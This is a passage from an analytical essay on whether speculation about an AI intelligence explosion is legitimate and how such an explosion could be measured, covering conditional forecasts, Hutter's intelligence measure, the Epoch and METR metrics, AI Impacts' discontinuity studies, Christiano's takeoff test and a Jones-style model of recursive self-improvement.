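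|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 50% | 0.1% |
| People harmed if it happens | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Expected number harmed | 500 | 10,000 |
| Share that a year's work would prevent | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected number saved | 50 | 10 |

An ethicist who considered only probability would choose the present problem, while one who multiplied probability by severity would choose the speculative one. The present problem is the better choice here because nobody knows how to do much about the speculative one. If a year's work could prevent more than 0.5 per cent of the speculative harm, the speculative problem would be the better choice. Nordmann and Rip are right that speculation takes effort away from other work, but they don't compare how much harm that effort could prevent in each case, and the comparison could favour either problem.

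A stronger defence is that a small probability is enough. Replying to Thorstad on whether humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argued that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit", because people who use it leave the objections to a claim unanswered and say that the claim deserves some probability anyway. Chalmers's 1 per cent argument for having a hundred people study the singularity is similar.

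The multiplication is correct, but the 1 per cent needs a justification. People tend to choose it because it sounds modest, yet it is ten times the figure in the table and ten thousand times one in a million. Thorstad's doubts are partly about whether we should assign an intelligence explosion a probability as high as 1 per cent, so assuming that figure doesn't answer him. The gambit also shows only that the stakes are high, not whether anyone can do anything useful. Chalmers's version is more convincing because he asks for only a hundred people's time, which they could sensibly use to find out whether the probability is really 1 per cent.

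### What speculation can teach

People can influence a technology most easily while it is new, when they know least about its effects, so waiting to learn more makes it harder to influence. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, discusses this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, as one reason why people who assess technology keep thinking about the future. He distinguishes four approaches: predicting the future, planning strategy for it, exploring possibilities, and critically examining the visions that people already hold. He agrees that bad forms of anticipation can make one future look inevitable or give planners an illusion of control. But he thinks Nordmann assumed that anticipation always means preparing for what we know will come. Several researchers whom Urueña cites had answered that they don't use scenarios that way. One of them, Marianne Boenink, uses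 scenarios to emphasise how much could turn out differently. People who have to compare several incompatible futures are less likely to forget that each one is hypothetical.

The philosopher Armin Grunwald is closer to Nordmann's position. He accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about new technologies, provided people clarify what is actually known about the imagined future. Even then, he classes it as explorative philosophy, never as applied ethics. Its three parts are interpreting what a vision means, identifying its assumptions about human beings, and examining what kind of knowledge supports it. This analysis can be applied to Kurzweil's forecast whether or not the forecast is true. It would mean separating the measured cost of computing from the assumption that intelligence rises as that cost falls, and both from the belief that merging with machines would be good for us.

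Diane Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, looked to the history of environmental ethics for reasons to keep speculating. She argued that speculation can bring out values that people would otherwise ignore, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. In a famous example from environmental ethics, the philosopher Richard Routley imagined in 1973 the last person on Earth destroying every other living thing before dying. If that seems wrong even though no human would suffer from it, then nature may have a value that doesn't depend on us. Nobody expected the scene to happen, but the argument doesn't require it to be probable.

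Nordmann does not object to such cases. He wrote that philosophers take an evil demon or a brain in a vat seriously enough to learn from it, but not to believe it. He and his critics therefore agree more than the titles of their papers suggest, but they disagree about whether speculation can support advice as well as insight.

An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School proposes that the more we have to guess about a technology, the more our ethical discussion of it should stay theoretical. Suppose a perfectly safe pill cured fatigue. Asking whether surgeons would have a duty to take it could teach us something about professional duties. But the answer wouldn't tell a medical college what to recommend about modafinil, a real drug that has side effects and affects people differently. The rule is good for detailed advice but too strict for general advice, because someone who knows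 almost nothing about a possible technology may still have good reason to recommend watching for it.

### Whether the singularity is a legitimate subject

Some critics think that the singularity doesn't deserve even theoretical attention. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the think tank Sapience Project, complained that critics had gone from attacking worries about AI to trying to declare the whole debate illegitimate. An American think tank had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites", and others mocked the singularity as the "Rapture of the Nerds".

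Academics have also made the religious comparison. Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that AI could never become superintelligence, wrote a chapter with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello called *Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic*. A belief is fideistic if people hold it on faith rather than evidence or argument. The chapter appeared in a 2013 book that Eden co-edited, in which a short rebuttal from a known critic follows each essay.

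Eden replied that serious writers reject the robot uprising of the *Terminator* films and worry instead about machines that are indifferent to people, as motorway builders are to an anthill. He also said that critics confuse two scenarios, one in which machines become superintelligent and one in which people do. He thought that all careful accounts nevertheless share three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

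The first two replies are effective against critics who attack films. The third overstates the agreement, because Good's argument does not require earlier acceleration and Vinge's soft takeoff might involve no clear discontinuity. Eden also notes that nobody in the conference sessions he organised argued for ignoring the risks of AI. That is weak evidence, since people who thought the subject worthless had little reason to attend.

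The charge of faith is about how someone holds a belief, so it can apply to some believers and not others. Chalmers, for example, gave premises that readers can reject one at a time. A person who would go on expecting the singularity in 2045 whatever happened to computers in the meantime is much closer to Bringsjord's description. The charge doesn't show that the belief is false in either case, but it suggests that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion should be able to name evidence that would change their mind.

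### One claim, argued badly and well

The claim that machines will improve themselves can easily become a faulty "if and then":

*If machines learn to design better machines, intelligence will explode. AI already helps to write its own code. So governments must decide now how people will live under superintelligence.*

The middle sentence reports a fact, which makes the argument sound stronger than Nordmann's examples. But the fact is only that machines help people design better machines. This does not meet the original condition, that machines design better machines themselves, so the argument should have kept its "if". The conclusion also does not address whether governments could decide anything useful before they know what the machines are like.

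A conditional forecast starts from the same worry. It says what would follow if some stated event occurred, without claiming that the event will occur. The figures here are again invented, since the purpose is to show the form:

*If AI systems can complete nine-tenths of a leading laboratory's research projects without human help by the end of 2030, there is a 20 per cent chance that progress on an agreed measure will at least double in speed within two years.*

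| | Faulty "if and then" | Conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Machines design better machines, with no date or test | AI completes 90% of projects unaided by the end of 2030 |
| Consequence | Intelligence explodes | Progress at least doubles in speed within two years |
| Probability | None given, then treated as certain | 20% if the condition comes true |
| Warning sign | None | The unaided share passes 50% |
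| Action | Prepare for superintelligence now | Outside reviewers examine the laboratory once the share passes 50% |

Someone who gives the condition a 30 per cent chance should give this whole sequence a 6 per cent chance. That might well be enough to justify a review, which would cost little compared with the possible harm.

Forecasters can also abuse conditional forecasts by choosing conditions that are unlikely to be met, because a forecast is neither right nor wrong if its condition never comes true. Giving the condition its own probability and date prevents this. A single forecast of 20 per cent is also hard to refute, because an outcome with that probability should still happen one time in five. Critics need a series of such forecasts to judge whether a forecaster's probabilities are any good.

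In a footnote about global warming, Nordmann observed that the forecast "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be submerged" led people to ask whether the trends were real and whether they could stop them, rather than to write an ethics for life under water. Those questions are about the present, and he thought that only present conditions could show whether the "if" might come true. A conditional forecast with a warning sign similarly keeps attention on present conditions.

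The method works only if the sign appears early enough. If a review takes six months to organise and the unaided share rises from 50 to 90 per cent within three months, the review will come too late. In a hard takeoff of the kind Vinge feared, there may be no useful sign. This is the most difficult case for Nordmann, because people who waited for present evidence would never prepare, but it is also difficult for his opponents, who would have to estimate the probability from argument alone. The most sensible preparations are probably those that would also be useful if change came slowly, such as learning to measure what AI systems can do.

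### When speculation earns attention

*Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), an article on the ethics of brain research, is an attempt to find criteria that separate irrelevant scenarios from useful thought experiments. For a thought experiment, the main requirement is that it teaches us something and that nobody presents it as a forecast. Speculation that is supposed to change what people do has to meet more conditions, which follow from the ways in which the arguments above go wrong:

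- Its author gives the "if" a probability, or at least a range, and a reason for it. Otherwise a possibility can quietly become a certainty.
- Present facts bear on whether the "if" is becoming more likely. Otherwise nobody can ever correct the estimate.
- The consequence doesn't depend on details of the technology that nobody can know yet, as advice about the perfect pill does.
- Some useful action would be impossible or much more expensive later. Otherwise it is better to wait.
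- The expected benefit is greater than that of the best alternative use of the same people's time.

Plans for the legal rights of uploaded minds fail at least the third and fourth conditions today. An absolute prediction horizon fails the fourth, for the reason Bostrom gave against it. The case for studying an intelligence explosion is much stronger and has improved since 2007. Nordmann suggested that an extrapolation can be recognised as reasonable if it supports currently funded research. Self-improving AI now passes that test.

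It has more trouble with the second condition. Laboratories can count how many projects their systems complete, but completing projects faster isn't the same as an intelligence explosion. The conditional forecast above assumed that everyone had agreed on a measure.

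## What quantity is supposed to explode or jump

Nobody can tell whether an explosion has started without an agreed measure of progress. Much of the disagreement about the singularity comes from measuring different things, such as computing speed, intelligence, test scores and economic output, which don't have to grow together. The same quantity can also appear to grow steadily on one scale and explosively on another.

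### Speed and intelligence

Chalmers argued that intelligence would explode but said little about what intelligence is. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, tried to fill that gap. He imagined a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world, run on computers that keep getting faster. He called the programs "insiders" and people who stay at biological speed "outsiders".

Hutter started from an argument Yudkowsky made in 1996, which covers the speed explosion in Chalmers's scenario but not the gains in intelligence. If computing speed doubles every two years when people do the research, it should double every two years of the machines' own time once machines do it.

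| Insiders' clock | Outsiders' clock | Computing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 4 years | 3 years | 4 |
| 6 years | 3.5 years | 8 |
| 8 years | 3.75 years | 16 |
| No end | 4 years | Infinite |

This growth is exponential on the insiders' clock but hyperbolic on the outsiders' clock, where the speed is 4/(4 − t) and becomes infinite after four years. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how someone measures both time and progress.

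If faster computers speed up the whole simulated world equally, its inhabitants think faster but everything around them also happens faster, so their lives feel the same. The only change they might notice is the outside world slowing down until it almost stops. If the extra computing power goes into more inhabitants instead, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter saw no clear reason why this should continue without limit.

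Outsiders would see different things depending on where the computing power comes from. In an "inward" explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into increasingly efficient computers. Outsiders could record the activity inside and replay it slowly, with a growing lag, until their recorders could no longer keep up. Hutter thought the activity might then look like noise, because perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from random data. In an "outward" explosion, more and more matter turns into computers, and the outsiders lose the competition for resources. In both cases they would see machines speed up, and perhaps become more intelligent up to a point, but they would never see infinite intelligence. Hutter concluded that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone being able to observe it.

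This argument is more convincing about the machines' inner workings than about their results. Mathematicians can check a proof that they could never have found, and patients can tell whether a treatment works. If the insiders kept sending out proofs and cures, people would have plenty of evidence that the machines' ability was growing, even if the messages between machines looked like static. The results might eventually become too complicated for people to check, but by then the explosion would have been visible for some time.

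Speed is also hard to separate from intelligence. A machine that speeds up while its surroundings don't has more time to think about each observation, and usually makes better decisions. A chess program that gets an hour for each move will usually beat a copy of itself that gets a minute. Hutter accepted that the two are hard to separate, though he suspected a limit to how much anyone can learn by thinking longer about the same information.

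### A measure with a ceiling

Hutter's preferred definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He and the AI researcher Shane Legg had turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ stands for each possible environment in turn. V is the agent's expected score in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The result is between 0 and 1. An ideal agent called AIXI gets the highest result, but no computer can run it because it would need unlimited computation.

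A measure with a maximum may still allow an explosion if the maximum is out of reach. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, the maximum would rule out an explosion because perfect play is within reach, as it is in checkers. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but computers can't search far enough to find it, so chess programs could keep improving without ever reaching the limit.

Hutter then showed that simply rescaling the score can remove this limit. Suppose that perfect play scores 1, and that at each time t before 1 the best program scores t, so the score rises steadily towards 1. If we instead score the same programs by 1/(1 − t), they score 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and the score grows without limit as t approaches 1. This is a mathematical singularity, but nothing about the programs or their games has changed. Hutter thought the original scale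 was closer to what people mean by intelligence, since a program that scores 0.999 on it is already almost perfect.

He also saw that a tiny difference in score might have enormous effects, so an upper limit on the score doesn't limit the consequences. Among machines that are all close to the maximum, a slight advantage could determine which survives, as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

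The limit comes partly from how Hutter and Legg defined the measure. It is a weighted average of scores that can't exceed 1, so it can't exceed 1 however capable machines become. A best possible agent provably exists, but the proof doesn't establish how far below it we are. Hutter doubted that people are close to the maximum, though he couldn't rule it out. Nobody can compute the measure exactly, so anyone tracking progress has to use a cruder one.

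### The same progress on two scales

Two of the most widely used measures of AI progress are the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, and the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Progress on the index has recently been close to linear, while the time horizon has grown exponentially.

The Epoch index combines the results of 37 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), according to the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early systems get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Epoch therefore estimates a capability C for each system and a difficulty D for each benchmark, using a curve of this form:

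share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Systems tested on different benchmarks can then share one scale, if enough other systems were tested on both. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, gets 130 points and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 150.

Rearranging the formula shows that the ratio of right answers to wrong ones is e^(a(C − D)), so each point added to C multiplies this ratio by the same factor. As with chess ratings, a linear rise in the index means an exponential rise in the odds.

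METR measures AI systems by how long tasks take people. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR's researchers combined three sets of tasks, mostly in software, that take human experts from a second to eight hours. They then estimated each system's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. METR fits its curve to the logarithm of task length, then converts the result back into minutes or hours. If it reported the logarithm instead, its exponential trend would be a straight line.

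Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the recent trend in its capabilities index at about 15 points a year, and an Epoch data insight from September 2026 puts it at 14. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150, while GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index score rose by 24 points and the time horizon grew about 61-fold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

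Estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from about three months, in METR's January figures, to just over four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives the slower estimate, which is for tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time.

The next table assumes that the index rises by 14 points a year and the horizon doubles every four months. The benchmark and starting values are invented.

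| Year | Epoch index | Score on one benchmark | Right answers per wrong answer | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 | 20% | 0.25 | 30 minutes |
| 1 | 150 | 50% | 1 | 4 hours |
| 2 | 164 | 80% | 4 | 32 hours |
| 3 | 178 | 94% | 16 | 256 hours |
| 4 | 192 | 98.5% | 64 | 2,048 hours |

Every column describes the same systems. The index rises in a straight line, the benchmark score levels off, and the last two columns grow exponentially. This is a problem for any definition of acceleration that relies on one curve. *Jolting Technologies* (2025), for example, defines acceleration as the second derivative of an overall measure of capability. Here that derivative is zero for the index and positive for the horizon. For the benchmark score, it is positive until systems get half the answers right and negative afterwards.

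A sudden change in the slope is more informative, because switching between two smooth scales can't create one. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that progress on both measures became about twice as fast in early 2024. This is good evidence that something changed, though both measures rely heavily on easily graded tasks, which AI companies have put a lot of effort into.

### Why neither curve can show an explosion

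The Epoch index has no natural zero, so percentage differences between scores are meaningless. GPT-5's score is 15 per cent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but that doesn't make it 15 per cent more intelligent, just as 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is about proportionate gains in intelligence, which the index can't measure.

The choice of tests also matters. Mythos made about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index. Outsiders estimated its score on Epoch's version and found it roughly on trend. Todd suspected that Anthropic's version included more coding and more tasks that require a system to act on its own. One of his readers objected that the outside estimate was only a conversion of Anthropic's own figures. If so, the two results are not independent evidence.

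METR's scale has a real unit, but an hour of work doesn't represent the same difficulty in every kind of task. A research paper requires someone to decide what to study, whereas METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Second Thoughts reports that METR rated how "messy" its tasks were from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

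The measured horizon also depends on the required success rate. Todd gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50 per cent reliability but only 1 hour at 80 per cent. METR warned in May that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the newest systems are near that limit.

Even a horizon that became infinite might not mean much. Suppose that a system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. If it makes h such mistakes per hour on average, its 50 per cent horizon is 0.69/h hours. Now let h fall in a straight line from 0.10 to zero over five years:

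| Year | Fatal mistakes per hour | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 7 hours |
| 1 | 0.08 | 9 hours |
| 2 | 0.06 | 12 hours |
| 3 | 0.04 | 17 hours |
| 4 | 0.02 | 35 hours |
| 5 | 0 | Infinite |

This resembles Hutter's chess example. The system steadily becomes more reliable, and its time horizon grows hyperbolically because of how METR defines it. A system that never made a fatal mistake would be very useful, but it wouldn't be infinitely intelligent.

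Many people expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, because a system that can plan and correct itself over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader replied to Todd that junior programmers don't become senior ones this way. Someone who can finish a multi-week task may still be unable to direct a project with a million lines of code.

A more basic difficulty is that an intelligence explosion requires machines to cause the improvement, and neither curve can show what caused it. Both curves would look the same if people did all the research and companies bought more chips every year.

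### Output, time and researchers

Measures that also matter outside AI testing avoid some of these problems. Todd prefers revenue, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for a system just because it does well on tests. He calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. One would expect an explosion to produce a rising growth rate.

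Todd also saw a simpler explanation. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was increasing. Suppose one company starts with 90 per cent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other starts with 10 per cent and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

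Time saved has an equally clear unit, but its growth still looks different on different scales. If AI saves a researcher a share s of the time that a project takes, the researcher can complete 1/(1 − s) times as many projects. Saving 50 per cent doubles output, 90 per cent multiplies it by 10, and 99 per cent multiplies it by 100. The same formula made Hutter's chess score infinite, but here both scales describe something real. The share s is useful for working out how much of the job remains for people, and 1/(1 − s) for estimating how fast research could go, because the number of finished projects determines how soon the next improvement arrives.

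The value of s is harder to determine, and people who agree on the unit can still disagree about whether the effect is large or barely noticeable. When Anthropic surveyed its researchers about Mythos, they estimated on average that it made them four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the true figure was about 1.6. Todd estimated that this would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of only about 1.2, since research also needs computing power.

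Another option is to count how many human workers the machines could replace. Todd estimated that all the computing power in the world could do the work of about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities. Because those workers would share GPT-5's limits, they could all fail at the same step and leave a project unfinished. A count of equivalent researchers is useful only if the machines can do the whole job or people know which parts they can't do.

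A rise in the price of computing power could be a warning sign. Todd expected that if AI workers became more valuable, companies would pay more for the chips that run them. Renting a common AI chip cost about $2 an hour, and one chip could run about ten GPT-5-level workers. The rental price had usually fallen by about 30 per cent a year, but it had just risen by 30 per cent in four months. A chip shortage would also raise the price, so the increase is at most a reason to look more closely.

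### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity as the number of years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years since the last record. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and has now reached 800. The 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

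Whether a measure has jumped depends on the trend one assumes it was following before. Suppose it had risen from 100 to 600 over the 250 years before the last record. A straight line rising 2 units a year, an exponential growing 0.72 per cent a year, and a hyperbola, on which 1/x falls by the same amount each year, all pass through those two points.

| Assumed earlier trend | Time to get from 600 to 800 | Discontinuity |
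|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 / 2 = 100 years | 95 years |
| Exponential | ln(800/600) / 0.00717 = 40 years | 35 years |
| Hyperbolic | 12.5 years | 7.5 years |

AI Impacts counts a jump of at least 10 years as a discontinuity and one of at least 100 years as a large discontinuity. By that standard, the same event can be almost a large discontinuity, a moderate one or none. Its researchers normally chose between linear and exponential trends, and leaned towards exponential when the data were ambiguous.

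The size of a jump can depend heavily on the trend used to measure it. The SS *Great Eastern*, which Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, using British warships as a guide to the largest ships of the time. But the size of those warships had been growing more like a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. The hyperbolic growth did not continue, and it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

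AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined how often technological progress jumps, as a guide to whether AI progress will. Its researchers collected about 90 suggestions from colleagues, readers and the internet, then looked for measures with enough historical data. They called a discontinuity "robust" if one of them judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

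| | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends studied | 38, in about 21 areas |
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 |
| Trends with a robust jump of at least 100 years | 12 |
| Events that caused those robust jumps | 10 |

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The share for all technologies may be lower, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and they describe their figures as a loose upper bound. Neither of their AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in an image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012, had a discontinuity of even ten years.

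Whether a technology jumped often depended on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

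Some jumps happened when a gradually improving technology became good enough to do a task for the first time. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further throughout the 1900s and 1910s, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. In 1919 the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. AI could produce a similar jump if steady improvement allowed a system to complete a whole job without help.

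Grace also noticed that growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance) rose by 0.4 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She cautions that this was a quick observation. If the pattern holds up, a jump would be a reason to expect faster progress to continue, but it wouldn't show that the technology was improving itself.

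### Christiano's test

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses only the size of the world economy. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The same applies at other speeds, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. "Slow" is relative, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by 19 per cent a year.

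A fast takeoff in this sense would be unusual but not unprecedented. Kokotajlo checked historical estimates of world output for AI Impacts and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, when no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when no earlier doubling had taken 24,000 years or less, though the records are sparse. He found no case after 3000 BC.

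Christiano's test doesn't distinguish explosive growth from other kinds. If dx/dt = g·x^φ, each doubling of x takes 1/2^(φ − 1) times as long as the one before, and x becomes infinite at a finite date whenever φ is above 1.

| φ | Successive doubling times in years | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | Never doubles in one year |
| 2 | 8, 4, 2, 1, ½ | Slow |
| 3 | 16, 4, 1, ¼ | Borderline |
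| 4 | 32, 4, ½, 1/16 | Fast |

When φ is 2, output that has just doubled in four years reaches infinity in another four, and the takeoff still counts as slow by Christiano's test. The curve is continuous throughout, so an explosion doesn't require a jump. The test measures how much warning people would get from economic growth.

The economy might give very little, even if AI improves steadily. An essay called *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides output into a part that AI produces and a part that everything else produces. Suppose AI begins at 0.1 per cent of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent:

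| Year | AI | Everything else | Growth in total output that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 103 | 4% |
| 2 | 10 | 106 | 12% |
| 3 | 100 | 109 | 80% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 113 | 432% |

The first one-year doubling begins shortly after the end of year 2, when output is only about a fifth larger than at the start. No four-year doubling has happened, so this counts as a fast takeoff under the test. But AI has grown at the same percentage rate throughout, and anyone measuring it separately would have expected the change.

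Forecasters would have to know which quantity to measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a debate that includes the reply that progress tends to look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to graph. This is a fair objection to anyone who finds a smooth curve afterwards and claims it would have given warning. It is weaker against people who choose their measure beforehand, as Christiano did.

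Gradual change can also be too fast to react to. The researcher Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still dangerous.

A sudden jump in a quantity can be followed by a long period without growth. Egypt's Pyramid of Djoser, from around 2650 BC, was 62.5 metres tall, when the previous record in Grace's data was 13 metres. Within about a century the Egyptians had reached 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later.

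## Whether AI research can feed on itself

An improvement in AI gives researchers better tools, and perhaps AI systems that can do research themselves, but it also leaves them with discoveries that are probably harder to make. Recursive self-improvement speeds up progress only if the gain in research ability outweighs the growing difficulty. The usual way to compare the two is with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why growth in rich countries had stayed steady although the number of researchers kept rising.

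### The growth model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a system of the same ability. Let L be the amount of research effort. The model is then

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × L^λ

where k is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage keeps falling.

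Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ / A^β

Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, and each doubling of L multiplies it by 2^λ. The growth rate therefore stays constant if A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of L, and this ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

If a fixed number of people do the research, progress slows whenever β is above 0. Things change if AI does all of it. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run about twice as many machine researchers, so L rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

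dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. It is exponential if r is 1, and it slows down if r is below 1. In the next table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
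| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 9 days | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. The formula gives an infinite value after less than two years when r is 1.9, and after about four and a half years when r is 1.2. Both are explosions, but governments would have much more time to respond to the slower one. When r is 0.7, there is no explosion even though machines do all the research.

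The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how fast it does so also depends on λ. Suppose r is 1.2 but λ is only 0.5, because machine researchers often duplicate each other's work. Each doubling then takes 0.94 times as long as the last instead of 0.89, and the formula reaches infinity after nearly nine years.

The weakest assumption is that L rises in step with A. Software that takes less compute to train doesn't always take less compute to run, and if it doesn't, the number of machine researchers would grow more slowly than in the model. But better software might also make those researchers more capable as well as more numerous, which would strengthen the loop.

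### Estimates of r

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They compared the rate of progress with research effort, which they measured by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. One of their results is the eighteenfold rise that Thorstad cites in the effort needed to keep computer chips improving.

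The rise in research effort doesn't rule out an explosion, because transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times over the same period while effort doubled only 4.2 times, which gives an r of about 5. If ideas are getting harder to find, β is above 0, but a sceptic has to show that β is greater than λ to establish that the loop would fade. For the American economy as a whole, the same economists' figures imply an r of only about 0.3, so the answer depends heavily on the field.

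Two papers from Forethought applied the model to AI software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson compared past gains in software efficiency with the growth in research effort, and concluded that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. The data come from a few areas of computing, and nobody kept good records of how many people worked on each. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden allowed r to start anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 and to fall as software approached its limits. They put the chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20 per cent. They calculated these probabilities by running their own guesses about r and the other inputs through a model,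 so the results are useful mainly for working out which guesses matter most.

In September 2026 Alan Chan and colleagues cited estimates of r of about 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean an explosion after full automation if nothing else got in the way. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated an r of about 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed that efficiency triples every year and that research staff and computers also roughly triple, so the two rates are about equal.

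The result changes a lot with the estimate of software progress. The next table shows the result for the range of estimates they collected, keeping their assumption that effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small systems | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest systems | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
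| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

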